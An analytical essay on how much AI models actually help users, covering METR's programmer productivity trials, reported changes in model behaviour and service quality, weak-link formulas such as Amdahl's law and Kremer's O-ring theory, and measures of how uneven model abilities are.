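If long use corrects first impressions, people who have just spent many hours with a model should know fairly accurately how much it helps them. Becker and colleagues incidentally tested this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025.

Sixteen experienced programmers took part in the study. They contributed to large open-source projects, which are programs whose code anyone can read and improve, and had worked on them for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. Before starting a task, a programmer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. Random assignment then determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among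 the best models of the time.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19%.

The measurement is not very precise, and it depends on times that the programmers reported themselves, with screen recordings as a check. However, Becker and colleagues got similar results when they measured and analysed the times in other ways. They also examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

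- The programmers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew the code so well that there was little for a model to add.
- The projects were large and complicated, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The models were unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to the code they did accept.
- The models did not know the projects' unwritten habits and rules.

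The trial had too few participants to establish how much each of these factors mattered. Several would not apply to someone starting a small program from scratch, and Becker and colleagues say AI might well speed up such work.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, both with AI and without it, but they misjudged how AI affected the time they took. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the hours seem shorter, but the trial did not test this. Outside economists and machine-learning experts did no better. They predicted time savings of almost 40%, even though they knew the design of the trial and stood to earn money for accuracy.

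This doesn't fit well with the idea that disappointment comes from experience. The programmers rejected most of the models' suggestions, yet they still thought AI had helped almost as much as they had hoped. They could see when a suggestion was bad, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. Long use probably makes users much more aware of errors they can recognize than of lost time. Users' impressions, whether enthusiastic or disappointed, are therefore poor evidence of how much work a model saves.

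### Rising standards and the second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025 because the tools had improved and programmers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It had 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned readers not to rely on them. The table shows the new results beside the results and expectations from the first trial. The ranges are confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance could have affected each measurement.

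| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast, first trial | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast, first trial | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards, first trial | 20% less |
| Measured, first trial | 19% more (2% more to 39% more) |
| Measured, second trial, returning programmers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
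| Measured, second trial, new programmers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

The new estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both ranges include no effect. The larger problem is that the trial required people to give up AI for half of their tasks, and many no longer wanted to. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

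The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI seemed most useful, so METR thinks the real savings were probably larger than it measured. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people from taking part. In addition, programmers often did something else while an agent worked and then could not say how long the task had taken.

METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit had grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) went further, saying the new data suggested that recent models sped programmers up materially. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers considered. One estimate, of 20%, used values that were deliberately chosen to favour AI, to see how much the missing tasks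 could matter.

METR's argument about selection is plausible, but it depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI speeds up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. A person who refuses to work without AI because it saves them hours may be right, or may be making the same mistake as the programmers who thought they were 20% faster. METR hopes to avoid the selection problem with shorter, more intensive trials that might pay better, or by giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

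The refusals are also the best evidence in these studies that people's standards rise. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who feel this way now see a tool that did not exist a year earlier as normal, and they will presumably expect the next one to be better. But METR recorded only that programmers did not want to give AI up, not that they had lost enthusiasm for it. A more direct test would be to have people rate the same answers before and after several months of using a better model.

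### When the model itself changes

Users who say a model has become worse are sometimes right. The best-known attempt to check, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first draft, the test of recognizing primes used only primes, but the revised paper added an equal number of non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, or about what guessing would achieve. Over the same months, GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

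The main cause was a change in how GPT-4 answered. Chen and colleagues had asked it to think step by step. In March it wrote out its reasoning, using 638 characters on average, but in June it left out the reasoning and answered only yes or no. Without the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the decline disappeared. The same thing happened with another arithmetic puzzle, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. GPT-4 improved at some other tasks, such as questions that required combining several facts. In *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time", Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

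Narayanan and Kapoor had replied to the first draft in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, where they distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. Models get their capabilities mainly from pretraining, which is too expensive for companies to repeat on an existing model. Companies then adjust the model's behaviour through cheaper rounds of further training, which can bring out an ability or suppress it. A model may therefore stop displaying an ability it still has, and a differently worded request may bring it back.

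The two sides also disagreed about how good GPT-4 had been in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had concluded that neither version could recognize primes, but the composites in their test had no factor below 30, which made them hard to spot. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and more than half of the composites in their range are even numbers, which the March version could recognize immediately. Both results can therefore be correct. GPT-4 could handle the easy cases in March, and by June it no longer attempted to tell primes from composites.

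Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction is little comfort to users. A person who has spent weeks finding instructions that work still loses something if the model stops following them. Such changes have continued. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also warns that none of the studies in this area reports how small a change it could detect. This matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time without any update.

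An episode at Anthropic shows that a service can deteriorate without any retraining. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the company's explanation. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted some of the models' output, and a third interfered with how the system chose each next word. Anthropic said that it never reduced quality to cope with heavy demand.

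In *Model output quality* (2025), its record of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. Willison's post *Anthropic*, from that September, quotes the company's explanation that its own tests had missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read.

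It happened again in spring 2026 with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the agent's default thinking time because long waits made the program seem frozen. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's record of its reasoning, so the agent became forgetful and repeated itself. On 16 April it told the agent to keep its messages very short, which lowered scores on one test by 3%. By 20 April it had reversed or fixed all three. Developers who connected to the models directly were unaffected.

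Anthropic said it never intentionally degraded its models. But it had knowingly chosen the shorter thinking time, after its tests showed that answers were much faster and slightly less intelligent, and it had told users about the change. It had also added the instruction to be brief on the day it released Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who tried that model in Claude Code during its first four days used a slightly weakened version, and may have underrated the model as a result.

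In both episodes, users noticed a real fault before the company could confirm it. This does not mean that most complaints have such a cause. Anthropic wrote that in March it at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, which suggests that there are always some complaints of deterioration. Companies also have much more reason to publish a detailed explanation when they find a fault than when they find nothing.

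### Narrow groups and outdated models

The people in these trials were unusual. BCG accepts about 1% of applicants, and METR's programmers were experts on the code they were changing. Breunig argues that programmers experience a very different AI than most ChatGPT users do. So the trials reveal little about an office worker who asks a chatbot to plan a trip, or about the people who missed GPT-4o because it had comforted them.

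The models in these trials also soon became outdated. Anthropic had already released Claude 4 when METR published its first trial in July 2025, and participants in the second trial used tools that are now about a year old. The size of the gains and losses will have changed since then. The finding that people misjudge how much time AI saves them may hold for longer, because it is partly about human judgment, but it comes from only 16 programmers.

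Neither trial recorded how enthusiasm changed from week to week, so neither can show how much each cause contributes to the usual disappointment. A study that measured this would need the original model to stay available, unchanged, long after release. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

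## Theory: why one weak skill can limit a whole job

How much one weak skill limits a job depends on how the parts of the job affect each other. The weak skill may only slow the work down or may ruin the result. Different formulas describe these cases, and all of them rest on simplifying assumptions that often don't hold for real jobs.

### The part that stays slow

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains, because some calculations have to wait for others. The formula that people now call Amdahl's law applies to any job whose parts take place one after another. Let *s* be the share of the original working time that AI leaves untouched, and let *k* be how many times faster AI makes the rest. The job then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its original time, so the whole job speeds up by

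1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If AI does nine-tenths of a job ten times as fast, then *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 10. The job takes 19% of its original time, so it gets done about 5.3 times as fast. If a better model does the same nine-tenths 100 times as fast, the speedup rises to 9.2, and at 1,000 times as fast it rises to 9.9. However large *k* becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/*s*, which is 10 here.

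People doing this job would hardly notice the improvement from 100 to 1,000 times as fast. But if the next model also did the remaining tenth 1,000 times as fast, the speedup for the whole job would rise from 9.9 times to 1,000 times. This is the arithmetic behind Mollick's claim that progress comes in jumps when companies fix a bottleneck.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that inserts and solders the cables of electric motors. The researchers calculated that it would raise the output of its stage of production by 81% to 99%. But that stage had taken only about a tenth of the 3,197 seconds spent on each motor, so they estimated that total output would rise by about 5%. Even a robot that finished the stage instantly would have raised total output by only 11%.

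Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones making a similar point about computers. A person at an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive.

### Chains of steps

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a job still gets done, but in some jobs one mistake ruins the whole result. Suppose a job has *n* steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and nobody can undo them, the model completes the job with probability *p*ⁿ. For a 50-step job, this is about 8% when the model is 95% reliable on each step, 61% at 99% and 95% at 99.9%.

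The table imagines six releases of a model, each of which makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Release | Reliability per step | Completes 5-step job | Completes 50-step job | Completes 500-step job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 2 | 95% | 77% | 8% | Almost never |
| 3 | 97.5% | 88% | 28% | Almost never |
| 4 | 98.75% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
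| 6 | 99.7% | 98% | 86% | 21% |

Progress here is steady, but it would not feel steady to anyone. Someone with 50-step jobs would find the first two releases useless and might call the fourth a breakthrough. Someone with five-step jobs would be fairly happy by the third release and might complain that the later ones hardly improved. Someone with 500-step jobs would still be disappointed by the fifth.

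Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest job a model can manage. If *p* is the model's success rate per step and *r* is the success rate the user requires for the whole job, the longest job has about ln *r* / ln *p* steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the user accepts a 50% success rate, a model that is 99% reliable per step can do a job of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable can do about 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, so short tests can make progress look slow when the length of job a model can do is growing fast.

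Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, and a stricter standard greatly shortens the jobs an agent can do. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) measured jobs by how long they take a person instead of by their number of steps. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's time horizon, the length of job it completes half the time, is then a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

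On this assumption, requiring 90% success instead of 50% cuts the longest suitable job to about a seventh of its length, and requiring 99% cuts it to about a seventieth. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour jobs would be 99% reliable only on jobs of about seven minutes or less. This would explain why the same agent can look impressive in a demonstration, where it has to succeed only once, and poor in a product that has to work every day.

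### Errors that spread and errors that agents fix

Both assumptions behind these numbers, that errors are independent and that nobody can undo them, are doubtful.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a task that required almost no thought. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

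The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more new mistakes a model made, probably because models trained to predict text learn to continue whatever pattern they are given. Larger models had the same trouble, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not. In 2025 the reasoning version of GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer without reasoning.

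An agent that can correct itself is much more likely to finish a long job. If it notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its remaining error rate per step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent that is 95% reliable at each step and repairs 80% of its errors does as well as one that is 99% reliable and repairs none, so its chance of completing a 50-step job rises from 8% to 61%. If it repairs 98% of its errors, the chance is 95%. A model could therefore become much more useful by learning to check its work, without getting any better at the individual steps.

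There is some evidence of such an improvement. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of failed attempts by an older and a newer model, and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. People may be even better at this. Ord noticed that METR's human testers completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. He warns that combining results from people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

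Hamilton (2026) compares the problem to a puzzle about cancer. Large animals have far more cells that could become cancerous than small ones, but they do not get correspondingly more cancer, probably because they evolved better ways of correcting errors. Agents that work for a long time may also need better ways of correcting errors.

Hamilton also fitted more flexible curves to METR's results, which suggested that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted this and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A falling risk would help explain why METR found that the longest tasks agents could complete with 80% success were four to six times shorter than those they could complete with 50% success. With a constant rate, they would be about three times shorter.

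However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show this. An agent might fail half of its tasks in the first few minutes, because they need something it can't do, and never fail the rest. The average risk of failure across all tasks would then seem to fall with time, but only because the impossible tasks had dropped out. Running the same task several times can help to separate the two explanations. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in an older set of results, the risk seemed to rise during a task. In a newer set, the answer depended on how METR had estimated the human times. All these findings rely on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

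Perhaps the most useful fact for ordinary users in Zhao's paper comes from Nguyen and Fithian. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Much of what looks like unreliability across tasks is therefore a model consistently succeeding at some tasks and consistently failing at others. Trying again helps when a model was unlucky, but helps much less when it always fails the task.

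### Weak links in economics

Economists arrived at a similar multiplication by thinking about firms. In 1993 Michael Kremer published a theory of production that he named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In its simplest form,

*Y* = *A* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *Y* is output, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the qualities of the *n* tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and *A* is the output when every task is perfect. Economists still use versions of this. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), for example, follows Kremer in multiplying workers' outputs together to get the output of a firm. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives cooks and drummers as examples of workers who have to get every part of the job right.

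Ten tasks of quality 0.9 produce 35% of the maximum output, the same as nine perfect tasks and one of quality 0.35. The formula also implies that fixing a weak task is worth more when the others are good. Raising one task's quality from 0.5 to 1 adds 19% of the maximum output if the other nine are at 0.9, and 50% if they are perfect. A company whose model does all but one task well therefore has a strong reason to concentrate on that task, which fits what Hughes observed about reverse salients.

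Other economists use a more general formula, in which they can choose how far one task makes up for another:

*Y* = (*α*₁*Y*₁^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + … + *α*ₙ*Y*ₙ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ are the amounts of each task, and *α*₁ to *α*ₙ are importance weights that add up to 1 in the example below. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is close to zero, tasks are like engines and car bodies, and extra engines are useless without more bodies. When *σ* is very large, the tasks are interchangeable.

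Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this approach in 2019 to study AI as a form of automation. They found that bottlenecks may restrain growth, although growth could still explode if AI automated all production of goods and ideas. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti built on this work and calibrated the formula to American data.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which tasks with a total weight of 0.9 increase tenfold and the rest, with a total weight of 0.1, stay the same.

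| Value of *σ* | Increase in output | Increase if AI's tasks became unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | None |
| 0.3 | 2.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 7.9 times | Unlimited |
| 2 | 8.7 times | Unlimited |

When *σ* is 0.5, the results match Amdahl's law exactly. Whenever *σ* is below 1, output has a ceiling that depends on the tasks AI doesn't affect. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with an unweighted version, in which total output would equal the amount of one task if every other task were infinite. As *σ* approaches zero, the scarcest task alone determines output, even when the others are finite. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

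The choice of *σ* matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for tasks must be lower. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. The formula predicts such a fall for an abundant input when *σ* is below 1. But this evidence concerns the whole economy, so it doesn't show how far a lawyer's good research can make up for a poor brief.

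### When nobody knows where the weak spots are

The formulas so far assume that people know which part of a job is weak. Gans's 2026 model of artificial jagged intelligence describes users who don't. It places all possible tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at points scattered randomly along the line and estimates the answers in between. Its estimates are good near those points and worst in the middle of long gaps.

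Gans explains the consequence with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, for an average of 5 metres. A person crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span beneath them, averaged over the walk, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In Gans's full model, a typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark that takes one question from each gap would therefore show an average error half as large as the one users experience.

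Let *λ* be the number of known points per unit of the line. Gans shows that the average squared error is 1/(3*λ*). Let *τ* (Gans's *q*) be the largest average squared error at which the AI still leaves the user better off, which is small when mistakes do serious harm. A user who can't see where the AI is weak should adopt it only if *τ* is at least 1/(3*λ*). The AI's average squared error could therefore fall from three times *τ* to just above it, with much better benchmark scores along the way, and the user would still be right to refuse it.

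A user who knew the AI's weak spots would do better, because they would use it only where its error was below *τ* and do the other tasks themselves. They would gain something even from an AI that was bad on average. Gans finds that this knowledge is most valuable when the AI is weak relative to the stakes, and becomes less valuable as the AI improves.

Doubling the number of supports under the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes crossing much safer, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. On this account, larger models make smaller errors, but their performance remains just as uneven. Spacing the original supports evenly would cut the average span that people experience from 6.8 metres to 5 without adding any supports. Gans argues that closing the worst gaps becomes a relatively better investment as models grow.

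The model depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. People may mostly ask about common subjects that the training text covers well, in which case they would meet the long gaps less often. Some benchmarks, such as Google's test of easy questions, also err in the opposite direction from the one Gans describes.

A user who doesn't know where a model is weak has to check all of its work, which also lowers the speedup in Amdahl's law. In the example with a speedup of 5.3, suppose checking the AI's nine-tenths of the job takes a third as long as doing that work by hand. The speedup falls to about 2. If the user knew which tenth of the AI's work needed checking, the speedup would be about 4.5.

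### The Cochrane reviews

The study in which GPT-4.1 redid twelve Cochrane reviews in two days is a good test of these ideas. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reported that the system, otto-SR, kept 96.7% of the relevant studies when it screened citations, while pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7%. The two rejected irrelevant studies about equally well. Otto-SR also extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people.

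If a review needs ten pieces of data and errors are independent, otto-SR would get all ten right 49% of the time, and people only 10% of the time. If a single error ruined a review, human reviews would almost always fail, yet doctors rely on them. One wrong number among many often makes little difference to the conclusion, and someone can correct it later. The chain formula therefore overstates the effect of errors for most of the work in a review.

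The idea that one weak skill can limit a whole job applies better to the rare steps that otto-SR couldn't do, such as asking authors for unpublished data. If a review depends on an unpublished result, screening can't supply it, so a person has to email a request and wait for an answer. If the answer takes two weeks and the rest of the work takes two days, the review takes 16 days. A system that did the rest in two minutes would save only two of those days.

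The comparison of two days with twelve years of work also overstates how much time the system saves. Justin Clark of Bond University, quoted by the librarian Gary Price, objected that it did only two of the big tasks in a review. People still had to design the review, search for studies and write up the results, among other things. A revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* adds a third task, judging the risk of bias in each study. If the tasks left to people made up a fifth of the twelve years, they would still take 2.4 years, and the whole job would be only five times faster. That fifth is only an illustration, and the real share could be smaller for these twelve reviews because their original authors had already designed them.

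### Ways around a weak link

Firms can reorganize work so that a weakness matters less. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm that gives AI several consecutive steps and has a person check only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again. The expected human time is the time for one request and check, divided by the probability that the AI gets every step right.

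In one of their examples, a job has three steps that take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes (the unit is arbitrary). AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considered each step separately, it would give AI only the last one, and the job would take 35.4 minutes of human time. But if AI attempts all three, it gets everything right about once in four tries. Each try takes a person four minutes to request and check, so the job takes 15.6 minutes on average. The firm therefore does best by giving AI all three steps, including the one at which it usually fails.

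The order of the steps matters too. Another example has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If they alternate, the firm does everything by hand, in 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. This saves time only if AI succeeds at each suitable step more than about 61% of the time. An improvement from 50% to 60% would therefore change nothing, but a slightly larger one would move both steps to AI at once, though it would save little time at first.

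Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use AI. The steps that AI performs in a workflow tend to be consecutive, and AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. These are correlations, and for one of the two datasets a language model had to supply the order of the steps.

Retrying works only if a person can recognize a wrong result, a failed attempt does no harm, and each attempt has an independent chance of success. METR's repeated runs suggest that attempts often aren't independent, since a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Some steps also have to happen in a fixed order. For example, nobody can analyse trial data before the trial's authors have sent it.

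People can also fill the gap themselves. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) keeps Kremer's multiplication but lets workers decide how to divide their time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker does two tasks, each with quality 0.7, so that output is 0.49 of the maximum. A machine then takes over the first task with quality 0.6, and the worker uses the extra time to raise the second to 0.95. Output rises to 0.57, even though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was.

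Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks left to them become more valuable. They also think that common measures of a job's exposure to AI exaggerate job losses by adding up tasks as if each were separate. Adoption can be sudden even if the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task is sometimes profitable only if the firm automates others with it.

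Their argument shows that a weak skill need not make a model useless, but Amdahl's limit still applies. The job can go no faster than the person who does the part the model does badly. That person must also know which part that is, and many of the BCG consultants who used GPT-4 on the misleading business case did not.

A further objection is that tasks may replace one another more easily than the weak-link models assume. A 2026 abstract of the Cochrane study, again titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, supports this. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64, and the additional evidence changed whether results were statistically significant in three of the twelve reviews. A review with nearly twice as many studies might be better than the original even if nobody had emailed any study authors. If so, emailing authors is one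 way to make a review more complete rather than an essential step.

How well this works depends on what the missing step would have provided. More published studies can make up for an unpublished one if it is similar to them. But researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results, so the unpublished data may differ from the rest in the way that matters to a doctor. Adding more published studies would then make the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

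## Tests of separate abilities: how uneven models are and how fast weak points close

To apply the weak-link formulas to a real model, we have to measure its abilities separately and put them on a common scale. Raw test scores don't provide that scale. A model that scores 90% in mathematics and 40% on picture puzzles isn't necessarily better at mathematics, because the mathematics questions may have been easier. Two groups of researchers have proposed solutions, both of which compare models with people.

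### Measuring unevenness against people

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, start with a list of abilities. The list could cover mental faculties such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use AI for. None of these is ideal. A model that scores well on a memory test may still do badly at work that requires memory, a full list of job skills can have as many as 14,000 entries, and the tasks people give to AI change from year to year.

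The next step is to compare the model with people at each task. Let *x* be the model's score, *μ* the average human score and *σ* the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people differ from one another. The model's z-score is then

*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*

A z-score of 1 puts the model ahead of about 84% of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues cap z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one task at which computers are enormously better than people doesn't swamp the others. Together, the z-scores make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, *J*, reduces the profile to one number by taking the standard deviation of the z-scores:

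*J* = √(((*z*₁ − *z̄*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*)²)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average z-score. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would have a *J* of 0, and so would a model that was equally far behind at everything.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The last row of the table extends their calculation to Gemini 4. It assumes a perfect score on AIME and takes the puzzle score from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles.

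| | AIME 2025 (human average 6.24, *σ* = 3.5) | ARC-AGI-1 (human average 64.2%, *σ* = 22.8) | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 4 | 15 (assumed), *z* = 2.50 | 98.5%, *z* = 1.50 | 0.50 |

On these tests Google's models have become much less uneven, mainly because they caught up on the puzzles. Almost none of the remaining unevenness comes from the models' mistakes. A model that made no mistakes on either test would still have a *J* of 0.47, because the average person does better on the puzzles, which leaves less room for a model to outperform people there. The two human groups also differ, since students have to do well in an earlier contest to enter AIME. Morris and colleagues make clear that two tests are far too few for a real profile.

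Any test with a maximum score tends to make models look more even as they improve, because scores for their best abilities stop rising at the maximum while the others catch up. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, used a test without a maximum and found that stronger models were more uneven. They asked 30 versions of 19 models to propose as many ideas as possible for 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model continued until an idea was too similar to an earlier one or made too little sense. The weakest models produced few ideas on every question, while the strongest produced very many on some questions and very few on others.

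Some of this widening would happen anyway, because a model that averages 35 ideas has more room to vary than one that averages five. The models were also from 2025 or earlier. But together, the two results suggest that whether AI is becoming less uneven depends on the test.

### Scoring ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how far models are from AGI, a fixed goal they define as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person.

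The test covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth ten points and divided into narrower abilities. Reasoning's ten points, for example, are split into two for deduction, four for working out rules from examples, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. Evaluators give the model tasks of each kind, using the best tests available at the time, and decide how many points it deserves. Because there is no fixed set of questions, companies can't easily train a model to pass, but two evaluators may give the same model different scores.

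| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

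The total score rose 30 points in about two and a half years, but three abilities did not improve. Both models earned all their speed points on reading, writing and arithmetic. They were slow at tasks involving pictures, sound or a mouse, or could not do them. Both could retrieve plenty of facts but scored zero for avoiding invented ones.

The zero for storing memories is the most important result. The tasks are ones people do without thinking, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day, the ending of a novel draft they read yesterday, or the new balance sheet format their office agreed on this week. A model can do these only while the information is still in its context window, the text it can consider at one time. Developers paste in an entire code base or connect the model to a search tool, and the result looks like memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion",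 meaning that a strong ability covers for a missing one, and argue that it becomes expensive and unreliable when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

Adding up the scores hides how much a zero can matter. Multiplying them, as Kremer's formula does with the tasks in a job, would have given both models a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, has no total score. It uses the median person as the bar for a system to beat on each of ten faculties, but its example profiles are of imaginary systems.

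Nobody seems to have repeated the full scoring for a newer model. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer evidence covers particular abilities and is much better for some than for others.

### Why abilities diverge

Models' abilities are uneven partly because models learn from what people have written down. Hendrycks and colleagues note that models are strongest where there is a vast amount of training data. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that such data mostly record what people did and said, and leave out the thoughts and feelings that led to it.

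Toner offers four other explanations, which concern both the work and the models. The first is whether anyone can verify success, which explains why reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has brought rapid gains in mathematics and code.

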